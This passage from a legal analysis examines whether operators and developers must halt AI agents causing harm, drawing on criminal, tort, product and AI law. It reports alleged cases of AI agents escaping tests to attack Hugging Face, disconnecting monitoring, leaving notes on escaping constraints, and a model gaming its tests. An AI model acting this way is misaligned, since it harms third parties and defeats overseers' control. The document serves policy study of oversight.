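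In *Miller*, Lord Diplock thought that the continuing-act and duty theories would lead to the same result, and preferred the duty theory because it was easier to explain to a jury. He will usually be right about operators, but the choice of theory matters when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers. Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act punishes an unauthorised "act" if the defendant knows at the time that it is unauthorised. If an operator discovers the break-in halfway through and leaves the agent running, the operator now knowingly commits the act under the continuing-act theory, but under the duty theory a prosecutor would have to argue that the offence also covers omissions. A prosecutor needs neither theory if the operator actively helps after finding out, for example by topping up the account the agent is emptying.

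### The president of a supermarket chain

*Miller* and *Fagan* each concern one man's own mistake, while *United States v. Park* (1975) concerns a large organisation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and the agency wrote to Park in January 1972. He asked the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the local vice-president was dealing with it. The inspectors returned in March and found that conditions had improved but there were still rodents.

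A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation "or promptly to correct" it, and that he had failed to do so. They didn't have to show that he knew about the rodents. If an officer raises evidence that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation, the prosecution must disprove it to convict.

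A duty "promptly to correct" is very close to a duty to halt. Applied to AI agents, *Park* would cover a manager who hears about the forged invoices at 09:35, hands the problem to a deputy and goes into a meeting. Delegating isn't a defence if the manager had already seen signs that delegation wasn't working. Park couldn't rely on that defence because the agency had written to him two years earlier about similar conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse.

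*Park* can't be extended to AI agents without legislation, though. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already made it an offence to hold food in insanitary conditions, whether or not anyone was at fault. The Supreme Court decided only which individuals within a company could be held liable for that offence. No comparable American statute makes it an offence for a company's AI agent to pay a forged invoice.

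The penalties aren't always trivial. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella, although they hadn't known about the contamination. Eckhardt's objection to guilt "without personal fault" is most persuasive here, since a fine on the company would have given it much the same reason to clean its henhouses.

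### Creating a continuing risk

Most disputes over AI agents will be civil suits for compensation rather than criminal cases. In civil cases, American judges rely heavily on the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, although these don't bind a court until it adopts them.

Section 321 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies when a person "realizes or should realize" that something they did has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm to someone else. They must then take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if the original act was blameless. Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third)* restates the duty for conduct that creates a continuing risk of physical harm "of a type characteristic of the conduct". In a South Carolina case from the 1930s, a company's trucks stalled on an icy road through no fault of its own. The company was still liable to a driver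 who came over a hill and hit them, because its men hadn't put out a warning.

This is the civil counterpart of the duty in *Miller*, with a looser test of knowledge. It fits the operator of an AI agent well, because the duty can arise even if launching the agent was blameless. It begins when the operator discovers the danger or should have discovered it, and what it requires depends on what a careful person could have done at that moment.

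Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third)* covers only "physical harm", which means injury to people, land or tangible property. Suppose a second company uses an agent to control a refrigerated warehouse for pharmacies. At 09:00 the agent turns off the cooling, and medicines worth $2,000 spoil every minute. An engineer understands the alert at 09:30 and could restore the cooling in two minutes, but doesn't restore it until 10:00. The avoidable loss is $56,000, the same as in the payments example. Because spoiled medicines are damaged property, section 39 gives the pharmacies a claim, while people who lose only money will usually need another legal basis.

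Courts in negligence cases are generally unwilling to compensate purely financial loss. In October 2015 a gas well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, began to leak, and its operator took almost four months to stop the leak. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage couldn't recover their lost income in negligence. Almost anyone in the area could have claimed some financial loss, and the court saw no workable way to decide which of those claims to allow.

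That reasoning is sensible for a gas leak but less so for an agent that empties a particular person's account, because the claimant is easy to identify and the claim can't exceed what the agent took. Courts make exceptions for people in a special relationship, and a contract may make an exception unnecessary. If the payments company holds its clients' money, it will normally have promised to look after it, so the clients may be able to claim the whole $120,000 and not just the part that followed the engineer's delay. A stranger whose money the agent takes has no such promise to rely on.

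Lost data is harder to classify than medicines or money, because a corrupted file isn't obviously tangible property, although the disk that stores it is. American courts have mostly considered this question in insurance disputes, and they have disagreed. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that a distributor had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped its computers' programming. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that damage to software and data was not damage to tangible property. Neither ruling settles what an operator owes to a stranger whose files its agent is deleting.

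Nuisance law has a duty that seems even closer to Howard's instruction. In *Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan* (1940), a council had laid a drainage pipe on a religious society's land without permission and put the grating in the wrong place. The society knew about the pipe because one of its members regularly cleaned out the ditch. Three years after the pipe was laid, it blocked and flooded a neighbour's land. The House of Lords held that an occupier "continues" a nuisance, and is liable for it, if he knows or should know of it and fails to take reasonable steps to end it in the time available, even if, like the society, he did not create the danger. Private nuisance protects the use of land, however, so it doesn't cover an agent that never affects anybody's land.

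### Employers' liability without fault

Under vicarious liability, an employer must generally pay for the wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. If the warehouse engineer carelessly lets the medicines spoil, the company must pay even if its directors didn't know and it had trained the engineer well.

Under current law, a company cannot be held vicariously liable for an AI agent's actions as it can for an employee's, because vicarious liability passes on a wrong that someone else has committed, and software has no legal duties to breach. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", or tools.

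Courts can often reach the same result by treating the agent's conduct as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, because the chatbot was part of its website and the airline had a duty to see that the information there was accurate. The tribunal handles small claims and awarded only a few hundred dollars, but courts that hear larger claims will probably find the airline's argument no more persuasive.

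A legislature could extend vicarious liability to software. The company would then owe the full loss, as it would under a rule like Crootof's. Someone would also have to decide when software has behaved badly enough to make the company liable, without being able to ask what a reasonable program would have done.

### Recalls

A developer that learns of a dangerous fault in its model is in a similar position to a carmaker that learns of faulty brakes. American law imposes only limited duties on the carmaker. Under section 11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires the recall, or if the seller begins one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Section 10 adds a duty to warn customers after the sale when a reasonable seller would do so. Regulators can order recalls of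 cars and many consumer goods, so the lack of a general duty to recall matters less in practice.

Not every state follows the Restatement. In California, where many of the leading AI developers are based, the standard jury instructions allow a jury to find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or modify a product that it knew, or should have known, was dangerous.

The usual argument for a limited duty is the cost of a recall. A manufacturer may have sold its product years ago to people it can't trace, and having to call everything back could ruin it. This argument applies quite well to a developer that has published its model's weights, but hardly to one that supplies its model over a network, because that developer still controls the model and can cut off a customer in minutes. Even carmakers can now make some repairs remotely. When Tesla recalled about two million vehicles over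 their driver-assistance system in December 2023, the remedy was a software update that it could send to the cars. The recall rule would be a poor guide for a court deciding whether a developer may knowingly keep supplying a dangerous model over a network, because stopping a service you are still providing is much easier than retrieving something you have sold.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

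Under European law, liability depends more on the product than on the manufacturer's conduct. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless or knew of the defect. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, as long as the claimant shows that one is likely.

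Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of updates needed for safety, if these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates, itself or through someone else, counts as having control.

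Suppose a developer sells a personal assistant agent in January 2027, and an update in March makes it delete its users' family photographs. The developer is liable even though the agent was sound when sold. The directive covers the photographs because it compensates people for the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. It is clearer on this point than the American cases on lost data.

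A developer that switches the agent off within two minutes of the first complaint will owe less because fewer people will have lost anything, but it has no defence against claims from those who have. The directive gives developers a reason to halt an agent but doesn't require them to. It also doesn't cover much of what business agents do. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses or for damage to property or data used exclusively for work. The manufacturer is normally liable rather than the operator, unless the operator has substantially modified the product. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. The payments company would recover nothing under the directive and in most cases would owe nothing.

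### How the doctrines compare

| Doctrine | Source of responsibility | Knowledge needed | Ability to stop the harm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medina standard | Command | Actual knowledge | Required | Unlawful killings by subordinates |
| *Miller* | Creating the danger | Awareness of the risk, for criminal damage | Required | A criminal offence must cover the harm |
| *Fagan* | A continuing act, so no duty needed | Whatever the offence requires | Implied | The act must still be going on |
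| *Park* | A statute and authority in the company | None | Powerlessness is a defence | Only some statutes |
| Sections 39 and 321 | Creating a continuing risk | Knew or should have known | Limits what care requires | Physical harm |
| Employer's liability | Employing the wrongdoer | None by the employer | Irrelevant | An employee must commit a wrong |
| US recall duty | An order or a voluntary recall | Depends on the order | Limits what care requires | Few cases without an order |
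| EU directive | Making a defective product | None | Control removes a defence | Individuals' injuries, property and data |

*Miller* and sections 39 and 321 come closest to the Medina standard. They base the duty on responsibility for starting the agent, which an operator plainly has, instead of on command. None of the three would reliably help a stranger whose money the payments agent takes, even after the engineer knows about it.

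### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its agents had escaped from tests. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Barmann also reports that the state wants damages. But the title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't include them, and civil penalties go to the government, not to Hugging Face.

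In its opening paragraphs, the state mostly alleges things that OpenAI did. It says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of, deliberately left out safeguards that its public models have, and told the public that it constantly monitored such tests. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents reached foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

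The allegation closest to a duty to halt concerns the weeks before the attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The two verbs describe different kinds of fault, because ignoring a sign means having seen it, which may amount to actual knowledge or wilful blindness, while missing one is a fault only under a should-have-known standard. The state doesn't have to choose between them yet. Bonta's newsletter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, says less carefully that the company "disregarded red flags".

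In its opening allegations, the state doesn't claim that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack on Hugging Face and let it continue. It cites OpenAI's own claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, as evidence of poor monitoring. A coalition of state attorneys general had gone further in August, accepting in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI "was unaware" of the escape while the attack went on, though they argued that it was on notice of the risk. They pointed to a report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, and to earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), they demanded that OpenAI stop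 all the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. If a company carried on after receiving such a demand, it would find it hard to plead ignorance of the next escape.

The alleged failure to monitor matters to both of California's claims, but in different ways. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it helps to show that OpenAI misled people, because the company had promised monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports an allegation that OpenAI didn't set up the continuous monitoring its safety framework called for. A company that hadn't promised monitoring would be harder to sue on this ground, even if it monitored its agents badly.

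Public nuisance law is more concerned with stopping harm, since its usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance. California wants such an order against a kind of testing that it regards as a continuing danger. It has to show harm to a considerable number of people. Hugging Face is only one company, but the state argues that everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer now bears the cost of protecting themselves. California's courts have been fairly receptive to such arguments. In 2017 an appeals court there upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. Oklahoma's supreme court, however, refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to a manufacturer's marketing of opioids. The lead paint companies had promoted their product knowing that it was dangerous, and California will presumably argue that OpenAI likewise knew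 its tests were dangerous. But knowing of a risk beforehand is different from knowing that an attack is under way.

The sum at stake depends on how the court counts violations. According to Headwaters Wire, the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the total is $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a small sum for OpenAI. If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack counts separately, the total is about $88 million. California courts have no single formula, and they often count the people a defendant misled, which could produce a much larger number.

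OpenAI has so far replied only through the press. Barmann reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found, and that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, since other developers have disclosed break-ins during tests, but it isn't much of a legal defence, because if every laboratory knows that its agents may escape, it is harder for any of them to call an escape unforeseeable.

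The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the missing records show that an employee recognised one of the earlier escapes while it was happening, could have ended it, and left the test running, California would have evidence of conduct very like what the prosecution alleged against Medina.

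## Laws, regulators' rules and company policies that require a halt

Courts apply duties like the one in *Miller* after the harm is done, one case at a time, but a regulator can write a rule in advance for a particular kind of system. Financial regulators did this for trading software years before companies began selling AI agents, because a faulty trading program can lose large sums before anyone finds the fault.

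### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, explains how SMARS malfunctioned on 1 August 2012.

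In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician had missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on, so orders that used the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, which now kept sending orders indefinitely.

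Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In about 45 minutes after the opening, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

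Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. Knight left SMARS connected to the market while its technologists looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

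The technologists didn't need to understand the fault to disconnect SMARS, any more than the engineer at the payments company needs to know who forged the invoices. They looked for the cause first, the same mistake Chevron's staff made at the Richmond refinery five days later.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, the SEC (2013) announced, in the regulator's first case under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers to have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading directly on exchanges. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, which were that it had:

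- no adequate check on orders as they left SMARS for the market,
- no firm-wide financial limit that would block further orders automatically,
- poor procedures for installing code and for responding to incidents,
- an incomplete written description of its controls, and inadequate reviews of them,
- a defective annual certificate from its chief executive, which vouched for "processes" instead of controls.

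The SEC came closest to recognising a duty to halt when it found that Knight should have given its technologists "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but that finding was about preparing for a malfunction. The SEC did not penalise anyone for leaving SMARS connected after the losses became visible, and the rule sets no deadline for disconnecting.

The SEC similarly described the 97 emails as a chance to find the problem before the market opened, and faulted Knight for not making such messages part of its monitoring. That is fairer than saying Knight had reason to know, because an email reading "Power Peg disabled" isn't obviously alarming, particularly to someone who joined the firm after 2003.

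### The European kill function

A 2017 EU regulation made under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which is the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they are connected to. A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, each order came from. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at any time to reach someone who does.

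The same regulation requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of unusual activity. The firm must also have a process for acting on alerts as soon as possible, including withdrawing from the market in an orderly way if necessary.

A payments company that followed these rules would have had an alert within seconds of the agent doing something suspicious, rather than after ten minutes, and somebody on duty with the power to stop it. The kill function would have limited Knight's losses but not reversed them, because it cancels unexecuted orders and can't undo completed trades. Like the American rule, the regulation mainly requires firms to have a process for halting, which is slightly different from making it an offence to know about the harm and do nothing.

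### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act makes different companies responsible for building a way to stop an AI system and for using it. Under Article 14, the provider, normally the developer, must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (European Commission, *Article 14*). This duty applies to every high-risk system, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the provider complies by supplying a system that people can stop. Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state or let any public authority press the button.

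Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend use of a system when they have "reason to consider" that using it according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor, as well as the national authority, without undue delay.

This test is much looser than the Medina standard, since the deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk. But the provider writes the instructions, and Perez points out that the deployer has no independent way to discover dangers the provider left out. The drafting is also odd in two places. If a system is dangerous only because the deployer ignored the instructions, the duty to suspend doesn't literally apply, although the deployer is then breaking a separate duty to follow them. And when the deployer identifies a "serious incident",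 it must inform people but isn't expressly required to suspend the system. That probably makes little difference, since a serious incident will usually give the deployer reason to think the system is risky.

Article 20 also requires a provider that has reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A provider could therefore have to switch a system off, but only if the system breaks the Act, and even then correcting the fault may be enough.

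None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and running water supplies. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. The operator's duty follows the same timetable, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms.

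Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without anyone having a duty under these articles to suspend it. The agent that pays suppliers and the one that let the pharmacies' medicines spoil probably won't count as high-risk.

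Perez criticizes the Act more broadly for fixing the order in which companies must tell each other about a problem but not the order in which they must act. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A company that puts its own name on a system or modifies it substantially can also take over the provider's role and duties, even if the original developer still runs the model and is better able to stop it.

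The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most AI agents. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are unacceptable.

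### Vietnam, Korea and China

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, has the clearest halt duty of any national AI law. When a serious incident occurs, the developer and provider must promptly take technical measures to fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension. Perez considers the law's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. However, suspension is only one of the developer's options, and operators only have to record the incident, report it and help to resolve it. If the payments agent ran in Vietnam, the engineer with the password would have to report the incident, but the developer would be responsible for the remedy.

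Korea has two relevant laws. Under the older one, on "intelligent informatization", the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or provider to carry out an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is a good reason not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no dedicated body supports it. The newer law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

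Two Chinese measures look more like the Medina standard, because they require a company to stop something once it discovers a problem. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services have had to promptly stop generating and transmitting illegal content when they discover it. Since July 2026, providers of human-like companion services that discover a major security threat have had to take steps such as limiting functions or stopping the service, and to keep the records. The maximum fine for breaking the 2026 measure is 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000.

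These are real duties to halt, but Perez observes that China wrote its rules to control information. "Illegal content" in China includes a great deal of political speech, so a law with the right structure can still require companies to stop the wrong things.

### Seven binding requirements in forty instruments

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. He counted an instrument if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a system to be built so that someone can halt it.

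| Law | Who has to act | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 26(5) | Operator | Reason to consider that there may be a risk | Its use of the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developer and provider | Serious incident | The system, if they or the state choose suspension |
| Korea, informatization law | Whoever receives an agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body | The technology or service |
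| Korea, AI law | Company under a minister's order | Violation found by an investigation | The violation |
| China, 2023 measures | Provider | Discovery of illegal content | Generation and transmission |
| China, 2026 measures | Provider | Discovery of a major security threat | Some functions or the service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Developer and its licensee | Developer knows that the licensee disabled labelling | The licensee's use |

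A California law requires some AI systems to be able to mark their output as AI-generated. If a developer has actual knowledge that a licensee has altered its system so that it can no longer do this, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. California's AI laws contain no comparable duty to halt software that is causing other kinds of harm, such as emptying someone's bank account.

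The figure of seven out of forty understates how common stop requirements are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem in much the same way. Another twelve are international agreements, technical standards and company policies, most of which were not meant to be binding. Of the remaining fifteen, which are national and regional instruments, seven contain a binding stop requirement. Perez also left out laws that regulate older activities in which people now use AI, so his count omits the trading rules.

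More important is his finding that only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's informatization law. The others provide for stopping a service, a licence or a violation. This distinction hardly matters for some harms, such as a companion chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm, where cutting off the service ends the harm as surely as shutting down the model. It matters more for an agent that has already started tasks elsewhere.

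### Reporting an incident without stopping it

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers normally have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the current version of New York's takes effect in January 2027.

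Neither law requires the developer to stop the model, and Perez notes that neither gives the office receiving the report the power to stop it. Having to report may prompt the developer to act, since it would not want to tell a regulator that a dangerous system is still running. But an agent losing $2,000 a minute would lose $43.2 million in the 15 days before the report was due.

The chatbot laws also rely mainly on informing people. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine and refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid operators to discourage users from taking breaks, but none of the thirteen statutes requires the operator to end the conversation.

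The PAUSE Act, a California bill that didn't pass, would have required an operator to silence its chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot would have stayed silent until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. This was a sensible answer to the problem of knowledge, because the pause would have come before any human judgment. In a case like Gavalas, where the plaintiffs allege 38 flags, it would have mattered much less whether anyone had read them.

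Federal law adds little. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was an export-control measure, and the voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September doesn't mention halting a system. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could include a procedure for halting agents.

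### American bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative they controlled. Developers would have had to describe in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

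The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July, would apply nationally. It would cover companies that offer others AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day, and the order would stay in force during an appeal.

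Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor, wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill would provide that, but it would require developers to halt an agent only when ordered to. A developer that learned its agents were causing deaths would have to report this within 15 days, but it could leave them running without violating the bill until the Secretary ordered it to stop.

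The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Its list of serious incidents excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The government could reply that breaking into a real company's computers was no longer part of the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this reply because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Legislators could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill.

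*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three more recent proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. That liability would give developers a strong reason to halt an agent, but as Transformer describes them, the three proposals mainly give powers to the government and don't specify what an operator should do when it discovers harm.

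None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act had gone to a House subcommittee. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### What the companies promise

The leading developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. These frameworks mostly deal with whether to train or release a model. The table draws on Perez, except for Microsoft's draft code, which THE Journal (September 2026) describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.

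| Document | What the company undertakes | Does it cover a system already running? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | To delay development and deployment "as needed", depending on what competitors are doing | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | To withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | To halt further development at a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | No |
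| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard 2 (2022) | To stop promoting a use for which a system proves unfit, fix the problem or discontinue the system | Yes, but halting is optional |
| Microsoft, draft code of conduct (September 2026) | To train models to accept shutdown | Yes, but the rule is for the model |

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy promised more than the current one. It committed the company to "de-deploy" a model already in use if it could not otherwise reduce the risk enough. This commitment applied after release, but it concerned a model's dangerous abilities, not an agent in the middle of doing damage.

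Companies also halt work without having promised to. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was gaming its tests, and had frozen some training environments in April. The same month, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, but continued developing the model. OpenAI thus halted some activities on a suspicion, which is more than the Medina standard would require. But outsiders learned of Anthropic's two decisions months later, and only because the company chose to disclose them.

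Microsoft's draft code for its models' behaviour ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop, but the code leaves open whether anyone has to stop it. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training when it was published, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. That would be a useful commitment if it became company policy, though it too concerns the ability to stop a model rather than a duty to do so.

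A customer or victim can't normally sue a company just for breaking its own policy. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer said in its framework that it would suspend any agent it knew to be causing serious harm, the state could enforce that commitment.

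This gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with SB 53, so the state can't necessarily enforce commitments in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Consumer law may fill part of the gap when a company misleads the public about its safeguards, as California alleges OpenAI did.

### Should a statute require a halt?

A statute could require the operator of an AI agent to halt it once the operator learns that it is wrongfully harming other people. The main argument for such a statute is that neither ordinary negligence law nor the AI laws reliably protect a stranger whose money an agent is taking. The statute would protect that stranger from the moment the engineer understood the alert, and the engineer's manager could no longer treat the decision to halt as a business judgment.

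A statutory duty to halt would also simplify some lawsuits. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence, and people still disagree about which precautions are reasonable. A statute could establish in advance that knowingly letting the harm continue without a good reason is unreasonable. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has sued several AI companies, argues in the same article that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem. He may be right about defective consumer products, but much of the harm from business agents falls outside those laws.

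Knight Capital's case suggests that a duty to be ready to stop would often achieve more than a duty to stop. The firm was losing $10 million a minute, so the threat of a fine could hardly have given it a stronger reason to stop. It lacked a limit that blocked orders automatically, and staff who knew when to disconnect. But Knight bore most of the loss itself. An operator whose agent is harming strangers doesn't have the same incentive to stop, and a halt duty would supply one.

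Another objection is that laws that depend on an official's order can be too slow. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other senior officials before ordering anything. By then, Knight would already have suffered all its losses. Government orders are better suited to dangers that last for days, or to a company that refuses to act. When harm happens faster, the people running the agent need to have a direct duty to halt it.

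Businesses that depend on a model may worry more about an unnecessary halt than a late one. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about the federal bill, since an order to shut down one model could interrupt work at every company that uses it. Perez would limit the disruption by requiring each emergency order to specify the activity to be stopped, include reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and state when operation may resume. An operator's own duty to halt is less disruptive because the operator can meet it by taking the narrowest step that stops the harm.

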